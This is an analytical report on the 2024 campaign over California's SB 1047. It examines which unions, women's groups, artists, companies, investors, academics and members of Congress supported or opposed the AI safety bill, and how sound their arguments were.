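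The statement is weak evidence of opinion inside the companies. The roughly 120 people who chose to sign were a tiny share of the companies' workforces, and the published totals combine current employees with former ones, who had less to lose. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, so anyone still working there who signed was publicly contradicting an employer. Hinton and Leike no longer worked for those companies, and Keele worked for Musk, who supported the bill. The statement does show that the companies' letters did not represent the views of everyone with inside knowledge.

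### Women's groups and artists

The National Organization for Women (NOW) supported SB 1047, although the dangers it describes are mostly outside the bill's scope. NOW is the largest feminist organisation in the United States, with about 500,000 members. The Verge published its letter to Newsom, along with SAG-AFTRA's, on 11 September. Christian Nunes, NOW's president, wrote that the dangers AI experts warned of "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". She reminded Newsom that he had stood up to lobbyists on reproductive rights, equal pay and paid family leave, and that women had repeatedly voted for him. In an interview she said NOW got involved because it worried about how unregulated AI could affect women. She also saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable.

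Nunes's comments after the veto were less closely tied to the text of the bill. In *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*, she recalled that Congress had failed to regulate social media in its early days, and that people had then used it as "a weapon of hate" against women, people of colour and LGBTQIA+ people. She accused Newsom of siding with companies that manipulate the information consumers get. SB 1047 did not directly address these concerns, which are those of an AI ethics group, but Nunes supported it as a precedent for making technology companies answer for harm.

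The claim that civil-rights groups stayed silent needs qualifying, because NOW, a national women's rights organisation, wrote to the governor in support of the bill before he decided. It considered a bill about catastrophe compatible with its work on present harm. One group cannot represent those that stayed silent, but its support shows that a rights organisation could back the bill despite the focus on catastrophe.

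Fund Her is a political action committee that had helped elect 12 progressive women in California in 2022. Its letter, published in the same article, focused on loss of control, the central fear of the AI safety groups, rather than on deepfakes or discrimination. It warned of a race to build "the first independent thinking AI", after which it would be too late to impose guardrails. Valerie McGinty, Fund Her's founder, also pointed to social media, which she said had done children harm that was now hard to reverse.

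The artists followed with a letter on 24 September. The Los Angeles Times reported that more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians had signed it, while *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*, a news item on NOW's website, put the number at more than 120. By the time of the veto, the co-sponsors were claiming more than 180. The signatories included Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay, Pedro Pascal, Mark Hamill and Mark Ruffalo.

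They thanked Newsom for the two performers' bills, then told him that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone". They wrote that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction, citing the employees' statement as evidence. They attacked the bill's "billionaire opponents", although Musk, one of its best-known supporters, was a billionaire too. They also made a political appeal, telling Newsom, "We voted for you." Hamill, Rhimes and Abrams had backed him against the 2021 recall attempt, and Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign.

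Individual artists emphasized different concerns. Sean Astin sent the governor his own letter, arguing that no other bill regulated the largest language models and the computer clusters behind them. Ruffalo spoke of terrorist attacks, stolen jobs and deepfakes in a single appeal, as The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024) reported. The director Adam McKay wanted Newsom to show that he would not "cave to Big Tech". The comedian Adam Conover dismissed much of the talk of a robot uprising as marketing, but supported the bill because he thought the industry's billionaires were causing real risks and doing too little to prevent them.

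With two weeks left for Newsom to decide, the SB 1047 coalition asked "creators and influencers" in *Help spread the word!* to record short videos, and offered them talking points or a draft script from the bill's sponsors. A companion page gave the public the governor's telephone number and suggested wording. The co-sponsors later claimed over 4,000 calls to his office in September and over 7,000 signatures on a petition run by Accountable Tech, an advocacy group. The artists' letter seems to have been more spontaneous. One of the signatories wrote it, according to the person who had been in contact with them.

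### How late the allies arrived

The table gives the date of the first letter, list or public statement described above for each supporter, with the reasons on record.

| Supporter | Date in 2024 | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | February | Catastrophe |
| Encode Justice | February | Catastrophe, and its cost to the young |
| Economic Security California Action | February | Corporate power and public access to computing |
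| Ironworkers' district council | By 2 April | None recorded |
| SEIU California | By 18 June | None recorded |
| AI company employees | 9 September | Catastrophe |
| SAG-AFTRA | 10 September | Catastrophe, with performers' injuries as a warning |
| NOW | 11 September | Women's safety and corporate accountability |
| Fund Her | 11 September | Loss of control, and the example of social media |
| Artists | 24 September | Catastrophe and corporate accountability |
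| California Federation of Labor Unions, UFCW | 29 September | None recorded |

Supporters rarely cited jobs as a reason to sign. Ruffalo mentioned them, but no union is on record as claiming that SB 1047 would save any. Corporate accountability was the more common second argument, made by groups with little else in common, from Economic Security California Action to the artists.

Apart from SEIU California, the Latino Community Foundation and the ironworkers, most of the bill's supporters outside the technology world backed it publicly only after the Legislature had passed it. The September letters therefore came too late to affect the bill's text or legislators' votes. The at least 16 Assembly Democrats who did not vote for the bill in August made that choice before SAG-AFTRA or NOW had publicly asked anyone to support it.

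Some of these groups may have decided to support the bill before September, when their support became public. SAG-AFTRA was following 18 other state and federal AI bills that year, most of them closer to its members' work, and could reasonably have put those first. Groups also normally write to a governor once a bill is on his desk, so the appeals of 10 and 11 September reached Newsom promptly, although they came too late for the Legislature.

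These supporters may still have had time to persuade Newsom. In the middle of the month he told the Los Angeles Times that he had not decided, and that with a bill like this it depended on "who the last person on the call was". He may have been joking, at least in part, but the remark gave both sides a reason to keep lobbying him.

The co-sponsors did not blame their defeat on missing allies. Olle attributed the veto to the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry", and the joint statement highlighted a "broad bipartisan coalition". But a press release issued on the day of the veto was unlikely to include self-criticism, and groups that had declined to join the coalition would not have appeared in it.

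SAG-AFTRA and NOW probably lost bargaining power by joining late. In the spring, a union or women's group could have made its support conditional on a provision for its own members, such as a rule on workplace surveillance or deepfakes, and then lobbied for the bill as partly its own. By September, the only choice was the bill as it stood or no bill. The two groups asked Newsom to sign a bill that they had no recorded part in writing and that left their members' most immediate complaints about AI to other laws.

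## Companies, investors and trade associations

Most of the technology industry wanted Newsom to veto SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, along with the main trade associations and two of Silicon Valley's best-known investors. Anthropic, however, judged that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm. Elon Musk and some smaller firms that build or use AI backed the bill.

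### The California Chamber's coalition

The industry set out its case most fully in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), a letter to Newsom dated 6 September. Ronak Daylami, who had testified against the bill in June, signed it on behalf of 14 organisations.

| Type | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| General and regional business groups | 5 | California Chamber of Commerce, Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce, National Association of Women Business Owners (California), San Diego Regional Chamber of Commerce, Silicon Valley Leadership Group |
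| Technology trade associations | 4 | Computer and Communications Industry Association, Tech San Diego, Technology Councils of North America, TechNet |
| Associations from other industries | 3 | Association of National Advertisers, California Land Title Association, Insights Association |
| Investors | 1 | National Venture Capital Association |
| Business group on lawsuits and liability | 1 | Civil Justice Association of California |

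Eight of the 14 had been on the privacy committee's list of opponents in June. The newcomers were the venture capitalists, the women business owners, Tech San Diego, the Technology Councils of North America and the two city chambers. No AI developer signed in its own name, but trade associations often take positions their members prefer not to argue in public. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, groups representing the industry's largest companies had opposed the bill since February, well before start-ups became vocal.

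The coalition considered the bill "broken at its core", so it did not ask for more amendments. It reminded Newsom that he had warned, at a symposium in Berkeley that year, about what could happen "if we chase a shiny object". It also quoted Nancy Pelosi, who had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed".

### The coalition's objections and the replies

The first objection was about liability. The California Chamber of Commerce said a developer would have to answer for harm from any model built on top of the developer's model, "even if they had no role in building that other model". For instance, someone might fine-tune a model on data about biological weapons that the original developer had never used. The Chamber compared this to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever put the engine in a dangerous car.

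The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had raised the same worry in June, writing that it was "not clear" developers could ensure safety across every modification below the fine-tuning threshold. But the Chamber was wrong that developers would be "automatically liable", because the final bill required reasonable care. Supporters replied that reasonable care did not mean certainty and that existing law already required it of AI developers. Notion (2024), a San Francisco software company whose products run on other firms' models, was blunter in a letter to Newsom and legislative leaders. It argued that a company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model should not release it without reasonable assurance against mass casualties.

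The Chamber also complained that "critical harm" was vague enough to include automated phishing campaigns, but a campaign would have counted only if it caused harm on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The Chamber raised a better question about reasonable care when it asked whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model if it could not rule out misuse by a stranger. The bill left that question to the courts.

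The Chamber also objected to the duties of companies that rent out computing power, saying that these would violate customers' privacy and drive them to foreign cloud providers. The June text would have required operators of large clusters to record a customer's identity, means of payment and internet addresses, and to keep the records for seven years, but only for customers who used enough computing to train a covered model. The Chamber's letter also criticized a requirement that operators predict whether a customer would "deploy" a covered model, but the committee had changed that word to "train" in June.

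On shutdown, the Chamber objected to "kill switches". In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), sent to Representative Zoe Lofgren on 11 August, Wiener had already pointed out that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. The June text expressed this clumsily, because it limited the duty to copies "controlled by a developer" but didn't apply that condition to the covered model itself. The final text applied it to both.

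The Chamber's broadest objection was that the bill regulated the development of AI instead of its uses. Notion replied that using AI to commit a crime was already illegal, so another law against misuse would add nothing. It said relying on such laws alone was like abolishing background checks for gun buyers because murder is a crime. The Chamber also criticised the bill for judging models by computing power and cost, which would leave cheaper but dangerous models unregulated. Newsom later made the same objection. Notion answered that computing power was a strong predictor of what a model could do, and that President Biden's executive order on AI used the same threshold. The Chamber's criticism has some force, but it is an odd complaint to make in a letter that opposed regulating models at all.

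Finally, the Chamber wanted to leave AI safety to the federal government. Many of its members had supported Biden's order and the voluntary commitments that developers had made to the White House. But the Chamber said it would support a similar order or bill in California the following year, based on standards from the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST. Wiener had little faith in Congress, which he wrote had passed no major technology legislation, apart from a law on TikTok, "since computers used floppy disks to share data". Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

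A fear for California's economy lay behind all these objections. The Chamber counted 35 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state. The National Venture Capital Association, which had signed the Chamber's letter, argued in its own *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that California depended so heavily on taxing capital gains that even a small exodus of AI start-ups could hurt its budget. Wiener replied that companies had also threatened to leave over the state's privacy law but had stayed. He argued that moving would not have helped them much because the bill applied to any developer that did business in California.

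### Two more letters from trade associations

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Consumer Technology Association wrote to Newsom separately on 30 August. In SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), they argued that the bill demanded the impossible because there were no standards yet for measuring how likely people were to misuse a model. They wanted the AI Safety Institute to develop those standards first. Wiener answered that NIST had published a detailed draft on misuse in July, and that legislators who waited for complete standards would never pass anything. Chris Painter of METR had told legislators in June what testing would cost, so some tests existed, but they could not necessarily establish that a model was safe.

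The two associations also claimed that the bill would make AI less safe by restricting red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The bill required testing, and the associations did not explain how it would restrict red teaming.

Chamber of Progress, which describes itself as a centre-left technology coalition, was more scornful. In Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, its policy director Todd O'Boyle said the bill had "more in common with Blade Runner or The Terminator than the real world". Wiener had already told Lofgren that such scenarios were not the bill's focus, and that it addressed tangible dangers such as new pathogens and attacks on the power grid. Seven other organisations signed Chamber of Progress's letter asking for a veto:

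- the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent employers;
- NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies;
- Engine, which lobbies for start-ups;
- R Street Institute and TechFreedom, two free-market think tanks;
- Context Fund, a group that campaigned against the bill on behalf of open-source AI.

Chamber of Progress says its corporate partners have no vote on its positions, so its opposition to SB 1047 does not prove that any particular company opposed the bill.

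### OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investors

Google and Meta wrote to lawmakers in their own names. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes their letters. Meta said the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google warned that it would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing AI.

OpenAI announced its opposition on 21 August, after Wiener had amended SB 1047, and said the bill would hurt innovation. Lovely writes in *Lies and deception* that the company's letter contained few arguments of its own and relied on the opposition of Pelosi and other members of Congress. Lovely is a harsh critic of the campaign against the bill, so his description may be uncharitable. OpenAI's position was surprising because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended to the US Senate in 2023 that the government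 license advanced AI models, which would have been stricter than anything in the bill.

The investors were more vocal. In June, Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, published a letter from more than 140 AI founders, who warned that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent", according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. A letter organised by Y Combinator included the claim that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

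Wiener called the jail claim "categorically false". He published a long reply to both investors on 1 July, and told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) defended itself in a letter to him on 2 August. The bill then required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and the firm argued that executives might be prosecuted over which risks they had listed. The certificate was vague enough to make that worry reasonable, but it did not support the jail claim, because perjury requires a deliberate falsehood and failing to foresee misuse is not one. Wiener removed the perjury penalty later in August.

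The same letter contains the most detailed argument that the bill would have covered start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz made three claims, of which only one holds up:

- It said that start-ups routinely spent more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that investors had given many of them more than that, but the bill counted only the cost of the computing used to train a single model.
- It said that at least three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. These models had used that much computing in their original training, whereas the threshold applied to further training of a model that was already covered, and no such model existed.
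- It said that the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. This was true on 2 August, and Wiener added the $10 million minimum later that month.

The firm also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it would burden interstate commerce far more than it would benefit California. The bill did not become law, so no court considered the argument.

Opponents sometimes disagreed about what was wrong with the bill. Andreessen Horowitz feared that it would impose duties on anyone who modified a covered model. Chamber of Progress instead complained to the privacy committee that the bill was too lenient on models built from existing ones and would therefore entrench the companies that owned the originals.

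### The open-source objection

The most serious argument about small firms did not depend on whether the bill covered them. It concerned open-source models and ran as follows:

1. A developer releases a model by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy and change it.
2. The developer cannot monitor or recall the copies, and someone may be able to strip out their safeguards with a little extra training.
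3. Under SB 1047, the developer of a covered model would have remained responsible for changed copies below the fine-tuning threshold.
4. Before publishing the weights, it would therefore have had to judge what strangers might do with them. If it judged carelessly and catastrophe followed, it would face penalties.
5. It could reduce that risk by keeping the model on its own servers. Start-ups and researchers that relied on free models would then lose access to the best ones, although the bill had never regulated them.

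Meta's Llama models were the usual example of open models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argued that closing models would make them less secure, because outsiders find and fix flaws in models they can examine. Meta and IBM had launched the alliance, whose founding members also included universities and the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

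The first four steps are sound if "responsible" means responsible for taking reasonable care. The fifth is a prediction about how companies would behave, which nobody could test in 2024. No released model was large enough for the bill to cover, so Llama could have stayed open at its existing size, and the danger was to the next generation of open models.

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who co-founded Creative Commons, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that the bill would make open models safer and more popular with the developers who build on them, because harm and liability for it would become less likely. Notion similarly argued that start-ups could not realistically check another company's model for catastrophic risks, but would have good reason to trust a model that its original developer had tested. But Lessig's argument is about models that companies still release, and critics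 feared that companies would release fewer of them. Both could have been right, since the bill might have led to fewer but safer open models.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shared the critics' fear but tried to negotiate first. On 8 August it wrote to Wiener with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models. The three organisations supported the bill's goals and applauded CalCompute. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. In the letter, which Mozilla (2024) published in full, they asked for four main changes:

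- a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance";
- lighter duties for developers, especially for derivatives of their models;
- a legal requirement to update the definition of a covered model regularly, so that it did not sweep in start-ups and academics as computing improved;
- a broader definition of open-source AI, to include models released with some restrictions on their use.

The August changes to the standard of care and the fine-tuning threshold partly met the first two requests but did not satisfy Mozilla. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" but said the bill would harm open source and make AI "less safe — not more". It objected that the bill still did not require the thresholds to change as AI proved safe. The bill did provide for yearly updates, but it did not require the thresholds to rise. Mozilla asked Newsom to "pursue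 alternatives", which amounted to asking for a veto.

### Anthropic, Musk and the smaller firms

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the only leading AI company to change its public position during the campaign. It proposed substantial amendments over the summer, and Wiener adopted some of them in August. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* attributed the most significant one, the limit on enforcement before harm had occurred or was imminent, to Anthropic and said it greatly reduced the bill's power to protect the public.

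After the amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain of this and still found some provisions concerning or ambiguous. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, counts this as support, though it was hesitant support at most. The co-sponsors' list of backers after the veto, reproduced in the forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, mentions employees of leading AI companies and several start-ups but not Anthropic itself, so the co-sponsors seem to have been cautious about claiming the company's support.

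Wiener therefore gave up a lot for one company's lukewarm approval, and the other large developers did not give theirs. But Amodei's judgement weakened the claim that no company could accept the bill, because Anthropic was one of the few companies likely to train a model the bill covered.

Elon Musk announced his support for the bill in late August. His company xAI was building large models, so the rules could soon have applied to it. He had long been concerned about advanced AI and had signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in 2023.

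Among smaller firms, Imbue offered the most relevant endorsement. In a letter quoted on the campaign page *Support for SB 1047*, Imbue described itself as one of the few companies that might eventually develop a covered model, and said it could do so safely and still compete. Notion, which had less at stake, told Newsom that the bill would place no new burdens on it and that it did not fear indirect effects from rules on its suppliers. The co-sponsors also named the start-up Magic.dev as a supporter.

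### Who signed what

Both sides claimed to be fighting Big Tech. Supporters pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Meta, three of the biggest AI companies, opposed the bill. Opponents warned that compliance costs would protect large companies from competition, and according to Astral Codex Ten, many of them called the bill an attempt by those companies to capture their regulators. The three companies' opposition makes such an attempt hard to believe.

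Supporters' account of the fight as Big Tech against the public is more accurate, but incomplete. Anthropic and xAI were on or near the supporters' side. Mozilla and EleutherAI were not fronts for Google or Meta, and at least some Y Combinator founders must have sincerely worried about losing access to open models.

The opponents had more trouble showing that they led a broad alliance of small firms. The California Chamber of Commerce said that the bill's critics were the widest range of stakeholders ever to unite over an AI bill, including start-ups, researchers and independent labs. None of these signed its letter. Twenty-three organisations signed at least one of the trade associations' three letters, and almost all were business associations or think tanks. Only a few, such as Engine and the women business owners, mainly represent small or new companies. The National Federation of Independent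 Business and the Coalition of Small and Disabled Veteran Businesses, which had both opposed the bill in June, signed none of the three letters, though they may have written separately.

The Y Combinator letter is therefore the best evidence of opposition among small firms. Its signatories outnumbered the 19 firms on the June list of supporters by about seven to one. But an investor organised it, and the founders signed before Wiener added the minimum cost for fine-tuning and dropped the perjury penalty. It is unknown how many would have signed again in September.

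Mozilla's opposition mattered more than the company's size suggests, because it was harder for Newsom to dismiss as self-interest than Meta's complaints about open source. Mozilla is owned by a non-profit, had spent 25 years competing with the largest technology firms, and told Newsom that the bill would strengthen those firms.

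## Academics and Democratic members of Congress

AI companies had money at stake in SB 1047, so legislators had good reason to seek advice elsewhere. In August 2024, prominent computer scientists wrote for and against the bill within a day of each other. Nine of California's Democrats in Congress then opposed it, relying partly on one of those scientists.

### The academics who supported the bill

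On 7 August, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both legislative houses, calling the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, 2024). Bengio and Hinton have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

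They conceded that nobody knew exactly how or when advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. But they considered the danger probable and serious enough to justify testing, and thought companies had too much to gain from neglecting precautions. They feared misuse, such as attacks on infrastructure, and AI agents that take significant actions without human direction. Some of these risks, they wrote, could emerge "within years, rather than decades". They considered the bill's requirements modest by comparison. Developers would not need a licence or government permission, and would not be strictly liable, which would have made them liable however careful they had been.

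When investors dismissed the dangers as science fiction, the professors replied that companies should then have no objection to being accountable for them. This reply was weak, because a company pays for tests, audits and legal advice whether or not the danger is real. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who founded the Google Brain research team, made that cost central to his opposition. In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, he asked whether start-ups should be spending their money on products or on lawyers, auditors and consultants to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". Ng exaggerated how many start-ups would have to pay, since few would ever have trained a covered model. The professors also gave a better answer, that the large developers had already promised to take many of the same measures.

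The professors made the bill sound slightly milder than it was by writing that it relied on companies' own assessments of risk, although the text at the time would also have required outside audits from 2028. They also called it less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China. Chamber of Progress and its allies told Newsom that some of its requirements went beyond the European Union's AI Act, in a letter that appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. These comparisons could both be right, since the professors compared whole laws and the trade groups compared individual provisions.

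Bengio argued separately in Fortune (2024) that the bill would help innovation in the long run, partly by encouraging research on AI safety. Lessig told TIME that Newsom had the chance to make California "a national first-mover in regulating AI". Other researchers supported the bill but were less alarmed than the four professors. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* told Newsom that its signatories had "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address", but all wanted him to sign it.

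Reporters found mostly institutional interests on this side. Fortune reported in July that the Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to effective altruism. Many people in that movement worry about extinction from AI. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, also advised xAI. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, responded to a list of supporters with such connections by writing "EA just doing EA things". Researchers in AI safety, the field in which Russell's centre works, also had a professional interest, because a law requiring safety tests would have made their expertise more valuable.

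### The academics who opposed it

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom journalists often call the "godmother of AI", was the bill's most influential academic critic. She criticized it in a Fortune opinion article on 6 August 2024. According to heise online's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law*, she argued that developers could not rule out every conceivable misuse of their models and that the bill ignored existing problems.

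Li's most distinctive argument was that the bill would "cripple public sector and academic AI research", as quoted in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. Universities cannot afford to train the largest models, so their researchers and students would suffer if liability led companies to stop publishing their models. CalChamber (2024) also quoted her fear that a "kill switch" would put these researchers even further behind the large technology companies.

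The bill's shutdown duty was meant to end once a model left its developer's control, so Garrison Lovely, in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, called Li's claim about open-source models false. That is a little harsh, since the text she was writing about stated the limit poorly. The correction also doesn't address her main worry, because a developer might still keep a model private to avoid liability, even if it never had to shut down other people's copies. Supporters could point to CalCompute, but by late August the bill provided only for a plan to create it.

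Ng shared the California Chamber of Commerce's broadest objection. He told KQED, in *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, that the bill made the "fundamental mistake" of regulating AI technology instead of harmful applications. Like the AI Alliance, he thought that fewer open models would make AI less safe. Regulating applications works well for an employer's hiring software, where a regulator can hold the employer responsible. But someone planning to black out a city will ignore rules about the proper use of AI, so this approach works less well for the harms in SB 1047. To prevent the attack, a law has to apply to someone earlier, and the developer is the obvious candidate.

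Ion Stoica, the director of Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, was listed first among the 228 signatories of an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill, followed by two other Berkeley professors, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia. The signatories said they would accept regulation "grounded in evidence and concretely making AI safer", but that SB 1047 did not meet this standard and would stifle open-source development and small businesses. Professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at several University of California campuses, including Berkeley, Davis, Los Angeles and Riverside, signed another statement opposing the bill, according to a California Chamber of Commerce article on Publicnow. Researchers at Caltech also wrote against it.

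Berkeley's computer scientists were divided, with Russell supporting the bill and Stoica opposing it. Opponents had a longer list of names, but the supporters included two Turing Award winners. Neither fact settles the matter, because the two sides disagreed about what models larger than any yet trained would be able to do and how companies would react to a law that did not yet exist.

Several of the academic critics had commercial interests. Fortune (2024) reported after the veto that Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Lovely noted that Andreessen Horowitz was one of its backers, and that neither Fortune, when it published Li's article, nor the members of Congress who cited her had mentioned the company. World Labs was not an obvious target for the bill, since a single training run above the $100 million threshold would have used more than two-fifths of the money it had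 raised. But Andreessen Horowitz was campaigning publicly against SB 1047, and readers who knew Li only as a Stanford professor could not take that into account. Ng was the managing general partner of AI Fund, an investment firm, and Stoica and Zaharia had co-founded Databricks, a data and AI company.

### Nine members of Congress

Zoe Lofgren of San Jose was the first member of Congress to send a letter, the day after Li's article appeared. She was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, which has jurisdiction over AI.

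| Date in August 2024 | From | To | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Lofgren | Wiener | Set the bill aside for further study |
| 13 August | Ro Khanna | The public | Statement of opposition |
| 15 August | Lofgren, Khanna, Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa | Newsom | Veto the bill |
| 16 August | Nancy Pelosi | The public | Find a better approach |
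| 19 August | Lofgren and Eshoo | Robert Rivas, Speaker of the Assembly | Do not pass the bill, even as amended |

Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna represented Silicon Valley. The other five signers of the joint letter came from elsewhere in the state, including Sacramento, Los Angeles and San Diego. The eight asked Newsom to veto the bill before the Assembly had passed it. They admitted it was "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on state legislation, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

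Their main objection was that the science was not ready. Lofgren wrote in her letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that there were no standardised tests that could confirm whether a model might cause critical harm. The joint letter, quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), described methods for understanding and reducing AI's risks as "still in their infancy". Lofgren also said the bill required companies to follow guidance from NIST that did not yet exist. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice answered the members in an open letter, *Setting the Record Straight*, saying that the bill did not require companies to follow the guidance. Like Wiener, he also pointed to what NIST had published in July. Lofgren was right that no test could certify a model as safe, but the amended bill did not require certainty.

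Lofgren also found "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Wiener replied on 11 August, in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had identified chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as potential threats from their own models. He quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Both described the evidence accurately, but Lofgren wanted proof of harm before legislating, while Wiener considered expert forecasts and early tests sufficient because waiting for proof could mean waiting for a disaster.

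Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) proposed that the federal government instead control the physical tools needed to make biological weapons. They pointed out that a modified model published in another state would still reach California over the internet. Both points are reasonable for biological weapons, although the bill would have applied to out-of-state developers that did business in California. But controls on physical tools would not help against cyberattacks, the other main danger the bill addressed, because those need no laboratory equipment.

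Lofgren repeated the industry's warning that developers would stop publishing open-source models, but she added two pieces of evidence. Meta had recently decided not to release advanced multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, in Europe because of its rules. And a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had just advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them yet. The Meta example supports her better. It shows a large developer withholding a product from a rich market because of regulation, which Wiener's argument about companies that had threatened to leave California did not address. The agency's advice was about the models of 2024, none of which SB 1047 covered.

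The last disagreement was over whether California or Congress should act. Lofgren and Eshoo reminded Rivas that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against attempts in Washington to override them, but they thought AI was different because it affected the whole country and required international agreements. Gandhi replied that Congress could override SB 1047 by passing its own law, and that its members were "mired in gridlock". Lofgren had also complained that the bill was moving quickly. Wiener pointed out that he had published an outline in September 2023 and that the bill had since passed five committees and a floor vote. He wrote that he had first heard of her concerns from her letter.

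The members who opposed the bill still supported parts of it. Lofgren supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and on 19 August she and Eshoo praised the new public reporting requirement for developers. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Pelosi and some of the other members to pass national versions of the provisions they had liked (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

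After Wiener announced his August amendments, Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House who represented San Francisco, said the bill was still "more harmful than helpful". In her statement, quoted by The Voice of San Francisco, she cited Li, "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher", and repeated Li's warning that the bill would stifle innovation. She said she wanted small entrepreneurs and academics, not Big Tech, to dominate AI. Wiener responded that he had "enormous respect" for Pelosi but "respectfully and strongly" disagreed, according to TechCrunch's *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as ‘ill-informed’*. He said every large AI laboratory had already promised to carry out the tests that the bill required.

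Some observers suspected Pelosi of an electoral motive, because Wiener was a likely candidate for her seat when she retired and her daughter Christine was a possible rival. Politico reported the theory, and Pelosi told KQED that her opposition "has nothing to do with elections". Nothing on record disproves her statement. The theory also doesn't explain why the eight other members had asked for a veto a day before she spoke. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, usually an ally of Wiener's, wanted more work on the bill too.

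### Present harm as an argument against the bill

Lofgren told Wiener that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks". Her examples were misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. The joint letter repeated the complaint and cited misinformation, disinformation and deepfakes. In their letter to Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo mentioned scams and pornographic deepfakes, and said they would support a "more thoughtful, targeted approach to address real-world harm".

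The members cited present harms as a reason to prefer other laws, but they were vague about which ones. Lofgren named no alternative bill in her letter to Wiener, and she and Eshoo named none to Rivas. Pelosi came closest, noting that the California Legislature had many other proposals before it.

AI ethics groups and scholars of AI's present harms had been making this kind of argument for years, and the letter to Rivas borrows from some of them. Its footnotes cite congressional testimony by Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising exaggerated claims about language models, and a paper on AI safety by Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe. According to Lofgren and Eshoo, the testimony "directly contradicted many of the assumptions underpinning SB 1047". But Bender testified in October 2023, before Wiener had introduced the bill, and Raji and Dobbe presented their paper in 2020. The footnotes therefore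 do not show that any of the three opposed SB 1047, although some scholars of present harms did criticise it themselves.

Business groups soon made the same argument. On 9 August, two days after Lofgren's letter, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) applauded her and complained that the bill stressed hypothetical risks and neglected "critical issues like misinformation". In September, the chamber also signed the coalition letter asking Newsom for a veto.

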